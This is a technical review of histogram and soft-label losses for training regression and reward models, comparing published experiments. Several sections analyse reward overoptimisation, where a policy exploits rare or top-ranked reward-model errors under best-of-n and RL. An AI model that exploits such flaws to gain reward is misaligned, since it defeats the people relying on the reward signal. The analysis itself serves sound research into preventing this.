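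They first tested whether HL-Gauss learns better features by swapping hidden layers between networks. They froze the hidden layers of a network trained with HL-Gauss and trained a new output layer on top with squared error. Test error on CT Position rose from squared error's original 0.176 to 2.54, whereas better features should have lowered it. In the reverse swap, HL-Gauss had a test error of 0.187 on the features learned with squared error. When they used the swapped layers only to initialise the networks and then trained all the layers, the error was 0.185 with squared error and 0.101 with HL-Gauss, close to the original result for each.

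They then froze a set of random features and trained only the output layer. The network trained with HL-Gauss had an error of 2.73, while the one trained with squared error had an error of 9.31. Better features can't explain this gap, because both networks had the same ones. Easier optimisation is also a doubtful explanation. With frozen features, fitting a linear output by squared error is a convex problem, so it has no poor local minima. If training came close to the minimum, the gap must come from what the output layers can express. The HL-Gauss layer had 100 outputs and a softmax, while the squared-error layer had one linear output.

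Two further experiments trained squared-error networks with an extra task, either predicting the full histogram or predicting higher powers of the label. Neither task helped much, and both networks generally had higher errors than HL-Gauss. Extra information in the training target was therefore not enough to reproduce the gain.

The evidence from the mixture of Gaussians is less clear-cut. This network also predicts a distribution, but as a weighted sum of bell curves instead of a histogram. Imani and colleagues point out that it always did worse than HL-Gauss. Yet it recovered 86% of the gain on Bike Sharing, 72% on Song Year and 57% on Pole. It recovered only 29% on CT Position, the data set that features most in the argument against extra information. On the other three, some property shared by both ways of predicting a distribution may matter.

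The direct evidence for easier optimisation comes from measurements taken during training. Imani and colleagues divided each gradient's length by the distance between the current loss and its minimum, so that the units of the loss wouldn't affect the result. On all four data sets, HL-Gauss reduced the training error faster than squared error in the first few passes, and squared error's gradients varied widely. On three data sets, starting with a wide Gaussian of eight bin widths and narrowing it over the first fifth of training gave slightly better results than using the narrow one throughout. This suggests that the width affects the course of training as well as the final solution.

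A test with sine waves separates learning speed from generalisation by measuring error on the training points. The network had to fit 500 points on the curve $\sin(\alpha x) + \beta$, and each loss used its best step size. HL-Gauss learned rapidly oscillating curves much faster than squared error. Squared error also slowed down when the curve lay far from zero, but HL-Gauss did not. Developers can avoid that slowdown by subtracting the average label before training, but shifting the labels does not remove squared error's disadvantage on rapidly oscillating curves.

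These experiments support easier optimisation more than any other single explanation, particularly for CT Position and Pole, but they don't isolate it as the cause. Imani and colleagues call their optimisation results preliminary and note that loss surfaces with different numbers of dimensions are hard to compare.

### Wrong labels and small changes to the input

Imani and colleagues also replaced a share of the training labels with random numbers from the label range. This harmed HL-Gauss and the one-bin target less than squared error, though more than absolute error. The result is encouraging for reward models because annotators make mistakes. But HL-Gauss and squared error both train the model to predict the average label, and if a fifth of the labels are random, that average moves a fifth of the way towards the middle of the range under either loss. The experiment also tested only random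 mistakes. If annotators consistently prefer long answers, the average label includes that preference, and changing the loss won't remove it.

In another test, they measured how much a network's prediction changes when its input features change slightly. Networks trained with a histogram loss were less sensitive than those trained with squared or absolute error. In classification, researchers have linked low sensitivity to better generalisation. But the test covers only very small changes around ordinary test examples, whereas a policy can rewrite a whole response.

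### Where the gain disappears

The time-series experiments, which forecast the oil temperature of electrical transformers, show that the benefit depends on the network. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, often did better with HL-Gauss, but linear models did much worse. The linear models' mean squared error rose from 0.071 to 0.383 on one of the four data sets and from 0.034 to 0.324 on another.

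Imani and colleagues suggest that HL-Gauss helps networks that are hard to train but does little for a linear model, which squared error already suits. This fits the optimisation account, but it doesn't explain why HL-Gauss did much worse than squared error on the linear model rather than about the same. The fixed range might have contributed, as they set it from the highest and lowest temperatures in the training data.

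The transformers trained with HL-Gauss had a higher average error than those trained with squared error on all four data sets. On three, the difference was within the uncertainty of five runs. On the fourth, squared error was clearly better, at 1.92 against 4.08. The transformers were small and started from random parameters, so the result may not carry over to a large pretrained model. But it gives no reason to expect that HL-Gauss will automatically improve results.

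A larger experiment was more favourable to HL-Gauss. Imani and colleagues trained convolutional networks to predict the future score of a fixed agent in 55 Atari games, and HL-Gauss had the lower error in most of them. The evidence was strong for absolute error ($p < 10^{-5}$) and moderate for root mean squared error ($p = 0.03$), which again suggests that the loss reduces typical errors more than large ones.

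### Larger gains in reinforcement learning

HL-Gauss became better known through work on value functions, which predict the total reward an agent will collect from a given situation. In 2024 Farebrother and colleagues replaced squared error with HL-Gauss in several established systems. Scores rose by about 30% on Atari games with networks that combine several expert modules, by 40% on the word game Wordle and by 67% at peak on simulated robot grasping. In a version of Asteroids, larger networks did worse when trained with squared error but slightly better with HL-Gauss.

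The pattern of results differed from ordinary regression in three ways:

- The two-bin target did worse than squared error when agents learned Atari games by playing, though it had nearly matched HL-Gauss in regression.
- Adding a softmax output without changing the loss brought no benefit, though it had recovered much of the gain on CT Position.
- HL-Gauss appeared to learn better features. Farebrother and colleagues froze the hidden layers of trained value networks and trained a new linear output layer to play the games. The features from HL-Gauss led to the best play.

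An unusual difficulty in learning value functions may explain these differences. In most of these systems, the labels come partly from the network's own predictions. The label for a move is the immediate reward plus a discounted estimate of the best next move's value, and that estimate changes as the network learns. Farebrother and colleagues tested how much this matters by training networks to evaluate the fixed policy that had collected the data, so the labels no longer depended on a changing choice of best move. Most of HL-Gauss's advantage disappeared. It also disappeared when they removed the randomness from the games. When they added noise to the rewards, HL-Gauss's performance fell more slowly than squared error's.

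The two accounts therefore conflict less than they seem to. Imani and colleagues studied fixed labels and found little sign of better features. Farebrother and colleagues studied labels that move, where a network has to keep its features useful for values it hasn't yet seen. They also tested the features differently. The swap tested whether a model trained with squared error could predict the same labels from them, while the Atari probe tested whether a new agent could learn to play from them. Both groups found that HL-Gauss performs better with noisy labels.

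In the 55 Atari games, HL-Gauss predicted the value of a fixed policy more accurately, but when Farebrother and colleagues evaluated a fixed policy, it improved play only slightly. The first study measured prediction error and the second measured game score. A more accurate value estimate changes an agent's behaviour only if it changes which move the agent ranks highest. Similarly, a more accurate reward model changes the result of best-of-n only if it changes which response scores highest.

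A reward model normally trains on a fixed set of human judgments. Its labels are noisy, as in reinforcement learning, but they don't change during training, so the large gains on Atari are weak evidence about reward models. The chess experiment is closer because its labels are also fixed. Farebrother and colleagues trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to reproduce the move evaluations of the chess engine Stockfish, using 15 billion labelled examples. Transformers trained with HL-Gauss solved more chess puzzles than those trained with the one-bin target. The researchers left out squared error because earlier work had found it worse than the one-bin target on this task. Together, these results suggest that HL-Gauss can help a transformer learn fixed scores when the data set is very large, although no single experiment compared it directly with squared error.

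### A scorer for language-model agents

*Seer* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses HL-Gauss in a model that resembles a reward model, to guide agents that answer questions by searching the web. At each step the agent proposes several actions, a second model predicts what each would return, and a third scores the resulting histories. The scorer is a language model with 9 billion parameters and an HL-Gauss output of 201 bins from −1 to 1. Its label is 0 if the agent's final answer was wrong and $0.95^m$ if it was right, where $m$ is the number of steps that remained.

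Those labels run only from 0 to 1, so about half the bins go almost unused. A label of 1 sits at the end of the support, but the bins are narrow enough that truncation biases its target only slightly. The target decodes to about 0.993, still well above the next label down, 0.95.

On GAIA, a set of questions that require research with tools, Zhou and colleagues compared this scorer with asking a language model to judge the options. The scorer raised accuracy by 0.9 to 22.3 percentage points for seven of eight agents and lowered it for the other. They didn't compare HL-Gauss with squared error, so the results don't show whether HL-Gauss caused the gains.

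Zhou and colleagues also varied the number of candidate actions from 4 to 32, which makes the search resemble best-of-n with an imperfect scorer. In 14 of 40 combinations of agent and test, accuracy was lower with 32 candidates than with some smaller number, though in several cases by only a point or two. The researchers suggest that a wider search raises the risk of choosing an overvalued action. As support, they report that the scorer agreed less often with a stronger model that knew the correct answer. For the largest agent on GAIA, agreement fell from 25% with 4 candidates to 10% with 32. But random choice would agree about 25% of the time with 4 candidates and 3% with 32, so the fall doesn't show that the scorer became less reliable. The drops in accuracy are better evidence that a wider search can do harm with an HL-Gauss scorer, although errors in the predicted search results may have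 caused some of them.

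## Training reward models on ratings and comparisons with soft targets

The scorer for web-search agents could use HL-Gauss because every training example came with a number. Comparisons don't include one, so developers who have only comparisons need another kind of soft target. They can soften the preference label, for instance by training the model towards a 90% preference instead of 100%. Alternatively, they can have the model predict a distribution over scores and train it on the probability that one response outscores the other.

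### Ratings, with a gate trained on comparisons

LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, Lenovo's 27-billion-parameter reward model, is trained on both ratings and comparisons. Chen, Yuan and colleagues describe the two training stages in *Label Distribution Learning for Reward Model*. In the first stage, they turn each rating into a discrete Gaussian, reasoning that a rating of 3.4 or 3.6 would also partly describe a response rated 3.5, and train an output layer to predict these distributions. In the second stage, a gating layer learns from comparisons how much weight to give each of several predicted distributions. The model adds up the weighted distributions and converts the result into a score, and the Bradley–Terry loss compares the scores of the two responses.

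The final scores can fall outside an ordinary rating scale. In the researchers' example, a correct answer to an arithmetic problem about apples scores 7.08 and a wrong one scores −3.46. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap means a 99.997% chance that an annotator would prefer the correct answer. Developers who want bounded rewards should check the range of the final score, even if training began with histograms of ratings.

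Chen and colleagues report a score of 95.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Another 27-billion-parameter model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, scored 94.3. Chen and colleagues don't compare Gaussian targets with another loss, so the difference could equally come from the data or the gate. RewardBench also predicts results on other tests poorly. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a second average that excludes RewardBench because of known data contamination. In that paper's results, an earlier version of the Skywork model scores higher than GPT-4o on RewardBench (93.8 to 86.7) but lower on another benchmark, RMB (60.2 to 73.8).

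### The flaw in the Bradley–Terry loss

For comparisons, steadier gradients are a weaker reason to change the loss, because the slope of the Bradley–Terry loss never exceeds 1 in size. If $\Delta$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score, that slope is $-(1-\sigma(\Delta))$, and it changes by at most 0.25 for each point of $\Delta$. By the chain rule, the gradient for the model's parameters is

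$$\nabla_\theta L = -(1-\sigma(\Delta))\,\big(\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_c) - \nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the gradient of each score has norm at most $g$, the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss has norm at most $2g$. The histogram loss has a similar bound, so switching to it from Bradley–Terry doesn't remove an unbounded factor from the gradient, whereas switching from squared error does.

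If every label for a pair favours the same response, a larger reward gap always lowers the Bradley–Terry loss, so no finite gap minimises it. Most preference data sets have only one label per pair, so nearly every pair is unanimous by default. If ten annotators judged each pair and nine preferred the same response, the labels would average 0.9 and the best gap would be finite.

A soft label has the same effect without the extra annotators. If $q$ is the target probability that the chosen response wins, the loss and its slope become

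$$L_q = -q\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-\Delta), \qquad \frac{dL_q}{d\Delta} = \sigma(\Delta) - q$$

The slope is zero where $\sigma(\Delta) = q$, at a gap of $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. For $q = 0.9$ this is $\log 9$, or about 2.2.

| Label $q$ | Best gap | Slope at Δ = 0 | Slope at Δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (hard label) | infinite | −0.50 | −0.007 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | −0.45 | +0.043 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | −0.40 | +0.093 |
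| 0.75 | 1.10 | −0.25 | +0.243 |
| 0.5 (tie) | 0 | 0 | +0.493 |

At a gap of 5, the hard label still pushes the scores apart very weakly, while every soft label pulls them back together. If gradient descent adjusted the gap directly with a small, fixed learning rate, a hard label would make the gap grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, adding about 2.3 points for every tenfold increase in steps. In practice, the size of the gaps therefore depends partly on when developers stop training.

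Reward gaps can grow large when the training data contains no ties. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on 32,768 comparisons and varied the share of ties, which they labelled 0.5. They measured the cross-entropy between each model's predicted preferences and those of a larger reward model standing in for the population. A model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.69. Without ties, a reward model with two billion parameters had a loss of 6.48, which implies reward gaps of roughly ten points or more. When ties made up a quarter of the data, the loss fell to 0.60.

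Ties corrected the size of the gaps between responses far more than the order of the responses. Accuracy rose from 93.6% to 94.7% on comparisons like the training data and from 83.2% to 84.9% on RewardBench.

If soft labels shrink every score by the same factor, best-of-n still picks the same responses. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, halving every score has the same effect on the best policy as doubling $\beta$, which developers could do without retraining the reward model. To achieve more than that, soft labels have to shrink some gaps between scores more than others or change how the responses are ranked.

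### Choosing the soft labels

Liu and colleagues' condition for good soft labels is that the average label for a pair, taken over annotators, should equal the share of the population that prefers the first response. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first response, and annotators can answer "better", "same" or "worse", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. If 60% answer "better" and 40% answer "same", the average label is 0.8, which meets the condition. These labels have a variance of 0.06, compared with 0.16 if annotators had to choose between the responses.

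A model has less to overfit when its labels contain less noise. The researchers prove that, for cross-entropy losses, any labels that meet the condition give a Rademacher complexity no higher than binary labels do. Rademacher complexity measures how well a family of models can fit random noise, and a lower value gives a tighter limit on the gap between training loss and loss on new data. Like the stability theorem for regression, this guarantee covers only new data from the training distribution.

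Uniform label smoothing usually breaks the condition. Replacing labels of 1 and 0 with 0.9 and 0.1 turns a population preference of 80% into an average label of 0.74, and a unanimous preference into 0.9. The theorem therefore doesn't show that label smoothing helps. Liu and colleagues suggest getting labels that meet the condition by telling annotators what the grades mean in numbers, for example that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response.

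They tested finer labels by sampling them from the preferences of a reward model with 27 billion parameters, then training two smaller models on the results. Each accuracy is the average of five runs on RewardBench:

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

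Replacing binary labels with exact probabilities raised accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.5 points on comparisons like the training data. The gain was larger on unfamiliar comparisons, which is encouraging because a policy also produces unfamiliar responses. But the experiment did not measure any policy's behaviour. Its finer labels also came from a stronger model and conveyed more of that model's knowledge, and human annotators may not grade responses as consistently as the model did.

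### Ordinal regression on graded comparisons

Some data sets record how strongly annotators preferred a response. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, for example, use seven grades from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). Developers could give each grade a fixed soft label, such as 0.95 for the strongest preference and 0.65 for the weakest, but they would have to choose those numbers themselves.

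Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the boundaries between grades from the data. Their method, ordinal regression, divides the possible gaps into intervals, one for each grade. If a grade's interval runs from $a$ to $b$, the chance that an annotator gives that grade is

$$P(\text{grade} \mid \Delta) = \sigma(b-\Delta) - \sigma(a-\Delta)$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Differentiating and simplifying gives a short expression for its slope:

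$$\frac{dL}{d\Delta} = 1 - \sigma(a-\Delta) - \sigma(b-\Delta)$$

This slope also stays between −1 and 1. It is zero when $\Delta$ is halfway between $a$ and $b$, so a grade whose interval runs from 0.5 to 1.5 has a best gap of 1. The strongest grade has no upper boundary, so its best gap is infinite, as in Bradley–Terry. With fixed boundaries, graded comparisons therefore avoid this problem for every grade except the two extremes.

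When the boundaries are learned, they and the scores can grow without limit. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model places every training pair in the correct interval, multiplying all scores and boundaries by any number above 1 lowers the loss. They prevent this growth by adding a penalty on the squared size of the boundaries.

They compared their methods with three simpler ways of using grades, on two data sets, three base models and two benchmarks. A version with symmetric boundaries had the best average in 7 of the 12 combinations. With a Llama model trained on HelpSteer2, it scored 84.3% on RewardBench, compared with 80.2% for the best simpler method. With Mistral trained on the same data, it scored 77.9%, compared with 80.0% for the best simpler method. Fixed soft labels had the highest RewardBench average of all the methods for one base model trained on HelpSteer2 and the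 lowest for the other two.

The researchers also measured the size of the Llama models' errors on RewardBench. The Bradley–Terry model misranked 433 pairs and the ordinal model 282, and the average gap on misranked pairs fell from 3.8 points to 0.5. Fewer large errors would help under optimisation, but the penalty on the boundaries also holds down the overall scale of the ordinal model's scores, which may account for part of the fall in error size. Ruling this out would require dividing each error by the model's typical gap. The 35% drop in the number of errors doesn't depend on scale.

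The learned boundaries also worked with some kinds of bad data. Accuracy hardly changed when Afsharrad and colleagues moved every label by one grade, and it held up when they replaced a quarter of the labels at random. Neither test covers labels that consistently favour the wrong kind of response.

### A score distribution learned from pairs

The Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model, introduced in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, predicts a distribution over the ratings 1 to 9 without any rated examples. It asks a language model to score a response and reads the probabilities of the nine digits as the next word, rescaled to add up to one. Training then maximises the chance that a rating drawn from the chosen response's distribution $p_c$ exceeds one drawn from the rejected response's distribution $p_r$:

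$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \sum_{i=1}^{9} p_c(i) \sum_{j=1}^{i-1} p_r(j)$$

Suppose the chosen response has probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 on ratings 5, 6 and 7, and the rejected one has 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 on ratings 4, 5 and 6. A chosen rating of 5 exceeds only a rejected rating of 4, which contributes 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. A chosen rating of 6 exceeds a 4 or a 5 and contributes 0.40, and a 7 exceeds every possible rejected rating and contributes 0.30. The total is 0.76, so the loss is 0.27. Ties have a probability of 0.20, and the formula treats them as if the rejected response had the higher rating.

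As with HL-Gauss, the reward is the mean rating, here 6.1 for the chosen response and 4.9 for the rejected one. Using the most probable rating instead lowered benchmark accuracy by 8.7 to 17.5 points, mainly because it produced many ties.

Although the prediction is a distribution, the target is still a hard label. Moving a little of the chosen response's probability from rating $k$ to $k+1$ raises its chance of winning in proportion to $p_r(k)$, so training pushes chosen responses towards 9 and rejected ones towards 1. The chance of winning reaches 1 only if the two distributions don't overlap, which a softmax can't achieve with finite logits. The optimum therefore requires infinite logits rather than an infinite score. The score stays between 1 and 9, so the gap between two responses can't exceed 8 points.

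Comparisons also leave much of the distribution undetermined. If both distributions in the example moved up by one rating, the winning chance would still be 0.76. A wider distribution can give the same winning chance as a narrower one if its mean also moves. The researchers present the spread as a measure of the model's confidence, but comparisons alone don't determine how wide the distribution should be.

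To tie the ratings to absolute quality, the researchers added labels of "good", "normal" and "bad", mostly from GPT-4o, and trained the model to place responses in the matching third of the scale. They call this Region Flooding Tuning. At first they counted only the probability inside the labelled thirds. But when the chosen response is good and the rejected one bad, any rating from 7 to 9 beats any from 1 to 3, so training didn't push the scores further apart within those thirds. They fixed this by extending the region that counts.

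The benchmark gains are modest. Replacing the loss with Bradley–Terry on the same 32-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points. For that model, the quality labels raised accuracy from 66.1% to 67.3% on PPE Correctness, which tests verifiable tasks such as mathematics, but lowered it from 91.3% to 88.9% on RewardBench.

A test on role-playing dialogue comes closer to optimisation because the reward model had to choose among 5 to 10 responses. When the training data included general comparisons, the response it scored highest was a good one in 51.2% of cases with Bradley–Terry, 54.1% with the new loss and 55.8% with the new loss plus quality labels. Random choice would give 25.5%. But picking the best of ten samples from a policy produces a KL divergence of only 1.4 nats, and overoptimisation often appears at larger divergences.

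Quality labels could also weaken the training signal for a policy. They pushed the scores of 100 high-quality test responses to between 7 and 9. Once a policy mostly produces good responses, its rewards may bunch near the top, and training slows when rewards vary little.

### Soft labels under optimisation

Two studies from 2024 trained policies against reward models with softened labels, and they reached opposite results.

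In January 2024, *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao) traced overoptimisation to the Bradley–Terry loss, which can be lowest when the gap between two responses' scores is infinite. In its example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The third response has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, the loss is lowest when its score is infinitely higher than the first response's, and a policy trained on these scores settles on the third response, whose true reward is 0.

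Their remedy updates the labels along with the model. After each pass through the data, every label moves part of the way towards the model's current prediction:

$$q_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,q_t + \lambda\,\sigma(\Delta_{t+1})$$

For a pair with unanimous labels, the gap $\Delta$ rises and the label $q$ falls until $\sigma(\Delta) = q$, when both stop. Where they stop depends on their relative speeds. In a continuous version of the updates, if $\Delta$ responds ten times as fast as $q$ to the difference between $\sigma(\Delta)$ and $q$, they stop at a gap of 1.6 and a label of 0.84. If the label responds ten times as fast, they stop at a gap of 0.05 and a label of 0.51, so the comparison has almost no effect on the model. Frequent comparisons move the score faster, so the method keeps well-supported preferences and discards isolated ones. Training still has to stop in time, because the gap for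 a pair with conflicting labels eventually shrinks to zero.

Zhu and colleagues then tested the method on language models. They trained reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters on comparisons labelled by a 6-billion-parameter gold model, and used PPO to train a 125-million-parameter policy against each reward model. With hard labels, the gold reward began to fall within a few thousand steps, but with iterative smoothing it kept rising. This is direct evidence that changing the labels can reduce overoptimisation. However, a policy trained on smaller reward gaps may also move away from its starting point more slowly, so comparing policies at equal KL divergence would give stronger evidence than comparing them at equal training steps.

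In June, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, tested uniform label smoothing as a baseline for their own method, GRM. GRM keeps the language model's original output layer alongside the reward output and trains it to go on generating the chosen responses. This discourages preference training from distorting what the model learned before. The table gives average RewardBench scores:

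| Base model and training pairs | Bradley–Terry | Label smoothing | GRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 68.2 | 70.6 | 70.8 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | 76.3 | 76.3 | 77.6 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 64.5 | 61.1 | 66.8 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | 68.2 | 72.1 | 78.4 |

Label smoothing helped in two cases, hurt in one and made no difference in the other. Its largest benchmark gain, 3.9 points, came with Mistral and the smaller data set. Yet when Yang and colleagues optimised against smoothed Mistral reward models trained on 20,000 pairs, the proxy reward rose while the gold reward fell rapidly, under both best-of-n and PPO. The smoothed models did worse than the other baselines. PPO ran without a KL penalty, which makes overoptimisation more likely, but that can't explain the result under best-of-n, which has no such setting.

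A problem with the formula in the paper's appendix weakens this result. Standard label smoothing adds a small term in $\log\sigma(-\Delta)$, which penalises large gaps, but this formula subtracts a second copy of $\log\sigma(\Delta)$ instead. With the paper's smoothing rate of 0.1, that leaves 0.8 times the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which is still minimised by an infinite gap. This may be only a misprint, but if the code followed the formula, the experiment didn't test label smoothing.

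If the smoothing was standard, the difference between the two methods could explain the opposite results. Uniform smoothing gives every pair the same optimal score gap, so much of its effect may be rescaling the scores, which doesn't change the response best-of-n selects. Iterative smoothing shrinks poorly supported gaps more than well-supported ones, so it can change which response scores highest. The studies also used different models and data, so this is only a hypothesis.

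Iterative smoothing is also limited because it would keep a bias that many labels share. Almost every pair in language data appears only once, so a preference is well supported if many other pairs favour the same kind of answer. A preference for long answers that appeared in thousands of comparisons would therefore remain. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they address random variation in the labels and that bias may also contribute to overoptimisation.

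GRM performed better than label smoothing in the same experiments. Best-of-n sampling with the Mistral reward models reached a gold reward of about 1.5 using GRM and 0.5 using ordinary Bradley–Terry training. When PPO was run with GRM, the gold reward rose along with the proxy reward. GRM keeps hard labels and the Bradley–Terry loss, so softer targets can't explain its advantage.

The later studies of graded labels focused on accuracy. Liu and colleagues reported loss and accuracy in November 2024. In the main experiments of the two 2026 papers, reward models scored fixed sets of responses. Afsharrad and colleagues argue that fewer confident mistakes should help reinforcement learning, but they counted those mistakes on RewardBench, whose responses didn't come from a policy trained against their reward model.

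## Why a reward model that fits well can still be exploited

Premise 3 in the argument for a histogram loss is that a better-fitted reward model has fewer errors for a policy to exploit. This holds when the errors are small, unrelated to quality and spread over all responses. But training pushes the policy towards the responses that the reward model overrates most, and a loss averaged over the reward model's training data can fall even if those errors remain.

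### What a better fit gains

Suppose the true quality of a policy's responses follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model adds an independent normal error with standard deviation $s$. On average, a share $1/(1+s^2)$ of a high score is quality and the rest is error. If $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, the response that best-of-n selects has an expected true quality of

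$$\frac{m_n}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

For 100 samples, $m_n$ is 2.51. The selected response has a quality of 1.77 if $s = 1$ and 2.24 if $s = 0.5$, so halving the error recovers nearly two thirds of the lost quality. Razin and colleagues add that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-n. In their experiments, more accurate reward models typically reached a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence.

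In this simple case quality never falls, because $m_n$ keeps growing with $n$ however large the error is. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a similar result for independent errors whenever extreme errors are rare enough. The paper suggests that overoptimisation happens in practice because a reward model's errors depend on the quality of the response.

A good average fit also guarantees less as selection gets harder. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, express this with two quantities. One is $\varepsilon^2$, the reward model's mean squared error on the starting policy's responses. The other, $C$, measures how far a new policy $\pi$ concentrates on responses that were rare under the starting policy:

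$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward model can overrate the new policy's responses by at most $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ on average. Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method, there are cases where it falls short of a policy with coverage $C$ by at least a quarter of that amount, so this guarantee is close to the best possible.

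For best-of-n, $C$ is $n^2/(2n-1)$, or about $n/2$. A reward model with a root mean squared error of 0.1 might therefore overrate the selected responses by up to 0.7 points with 100 samples and 2.2 points with 1,000. To keep the same guarantee with ten times as many samples, developers would need to cut mean squared error by 90%. The reductions in the regression experiments were much smaller. On Bike Sharing, HL-Gauss reduced mean squared error by 18%, which would allow about 22% more samples. On CT Position and Pole, it reduced typical errors but not mean squared error, so the guarantee would not have improved.

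### Rare errors and errors at the top

Now give the reward model with $s = 0.5$ a rare flaw. One response in 1,000, whatever its quality, contains a pattern that adds 10 points to its score. This adds only $10^2/1{,}000 = 0.1$ to the mean squared error, which rises from 0.25 to 0.35. The model with $s = 1$ and no flaw has a mean squared error of 1. The table compares the true quality of the responses that best-of-n selects with each model:

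| Samples | Chance of drawing a flawed response | Quality, error 0.35 with flaw | Quality, error 1 without flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.36 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.03 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.22 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1.35 | 2.72 |

With 100 samples, the better-fitted model still selects better responses, but with 1,000 it usually selects a flawed one, so it does worse than it did with 10. Developers could easily miss this problem, because a held-out set of 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of containing no flawed ones.

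A histogram loss might even correct such errors less well than squared error does, because its gradient is bounded, so rare large errors influence training less. This is an inference, but it is consistent with the regression results, where HL-Gauss reduced typical errors more than large ones.

Flaws needn't be rare to do harm. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers problems with right and wrong answers, whose scores follow normal distributions with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers have a wider spread, more samples first help and then hurt. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right answer at roughly

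$$n^\star = e^{d^2/2}, \qquad d = \frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}$$

If the mean scores of right and wrong answers are 2 points apart, and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, the wrong answers catch up at about 3,000 samples. Such a reward model ranks a right answer above a wrong one 87% of the time. Pairwise accuracy can't distinguish it from a reward model with the same means and a standard deviation of 1.275 for both kinds of answer, whose wrong answers never catch up.

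Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculate that a reward model's errors matter most among the highest-scoring responses. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, 63% of the policy's responses come from the top tenth of scores and fewer than one in 10,000 from the bottom tenth. They also found that a reward model that ranked only the best 10% of responses correctly came close to the optimum at moderate KL divergence. The calculations assume that equally good responses always get equal scores, so they leave out flaws like the one in the table.

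Their experiments also support concentrating on the best responses. GPT-4.1 wrote a grading rubric for each prompt, and a smaller model used the rubrics to reward a policy with 8 billion parameters. On one set of general prompts, the policy won 31.3% of comparisons with a stronger model. This rose to 33.5% when GPT-4.1 refined each rubric by comparing two responses from a middling model, 36.8% with two responses from a strong model, and 39.7% with four varied pairs of strong responses. An ordinary histogram loss instead gives examples at the bottom of the scale as much weight as those at the top.

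### When the policy leaves the training data

Best-of-n picks from responses the starting policy could already produce with reasonable probability. Under reinforcement learning, responses can become common even if they were once so rare that the reward model's training data contained nothing like them. Ackermann and colleagues explain why labelling more responses from the starting policy may not solve this. A reward model usually can't reproduce human judgment exactly, so training finds the best approximation for the responses in the data. Similarly, if a straight line is fitted to one part of a curve, adding more points from that part won't make the line fit the next part.

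A loss that is easier to optimise brings the reward model closer to the best approximation of human judgment on the starting policy's responses, but that may not be the best approximation for the responses the policy produces later in training. A histogram loss may lead to a different approximation, but its steadier gradients are no reason to expect better accuracy on unfamiliar responses. This problem should shrink as reward models become more flexible, because a model that could match human judgment on every response would learn to do so given unlimited data, as long as the starting policy gave every response some probability.

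Ackermann and colleagues address this by retraining the reward model on the same labels during the policy's training, giving more weight to comparisons between responses that the current policy is more likely to produce. In a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the policy's summaries scored higher than reference summaries under the gold reward model 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. This is weaker evidence for the reweighting itself because the method also measures the KL penalty from a more recent policy. In a separate single run, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, compared with 71.7% for the full method. The reweighting was also slight, because the researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001, so a pair that had become a million times as likely counted at most 1.4% more.

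*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) gives a more direct comparison. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to write short stories. The expert was Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model, which critiqued each story and scored it out of 100. A proxy based on Qwen3-8B learned to imitate this grading and supplied the reward. Every few hundred steps, the expert graded new stories from the current policy and the researchers updated the proxy.

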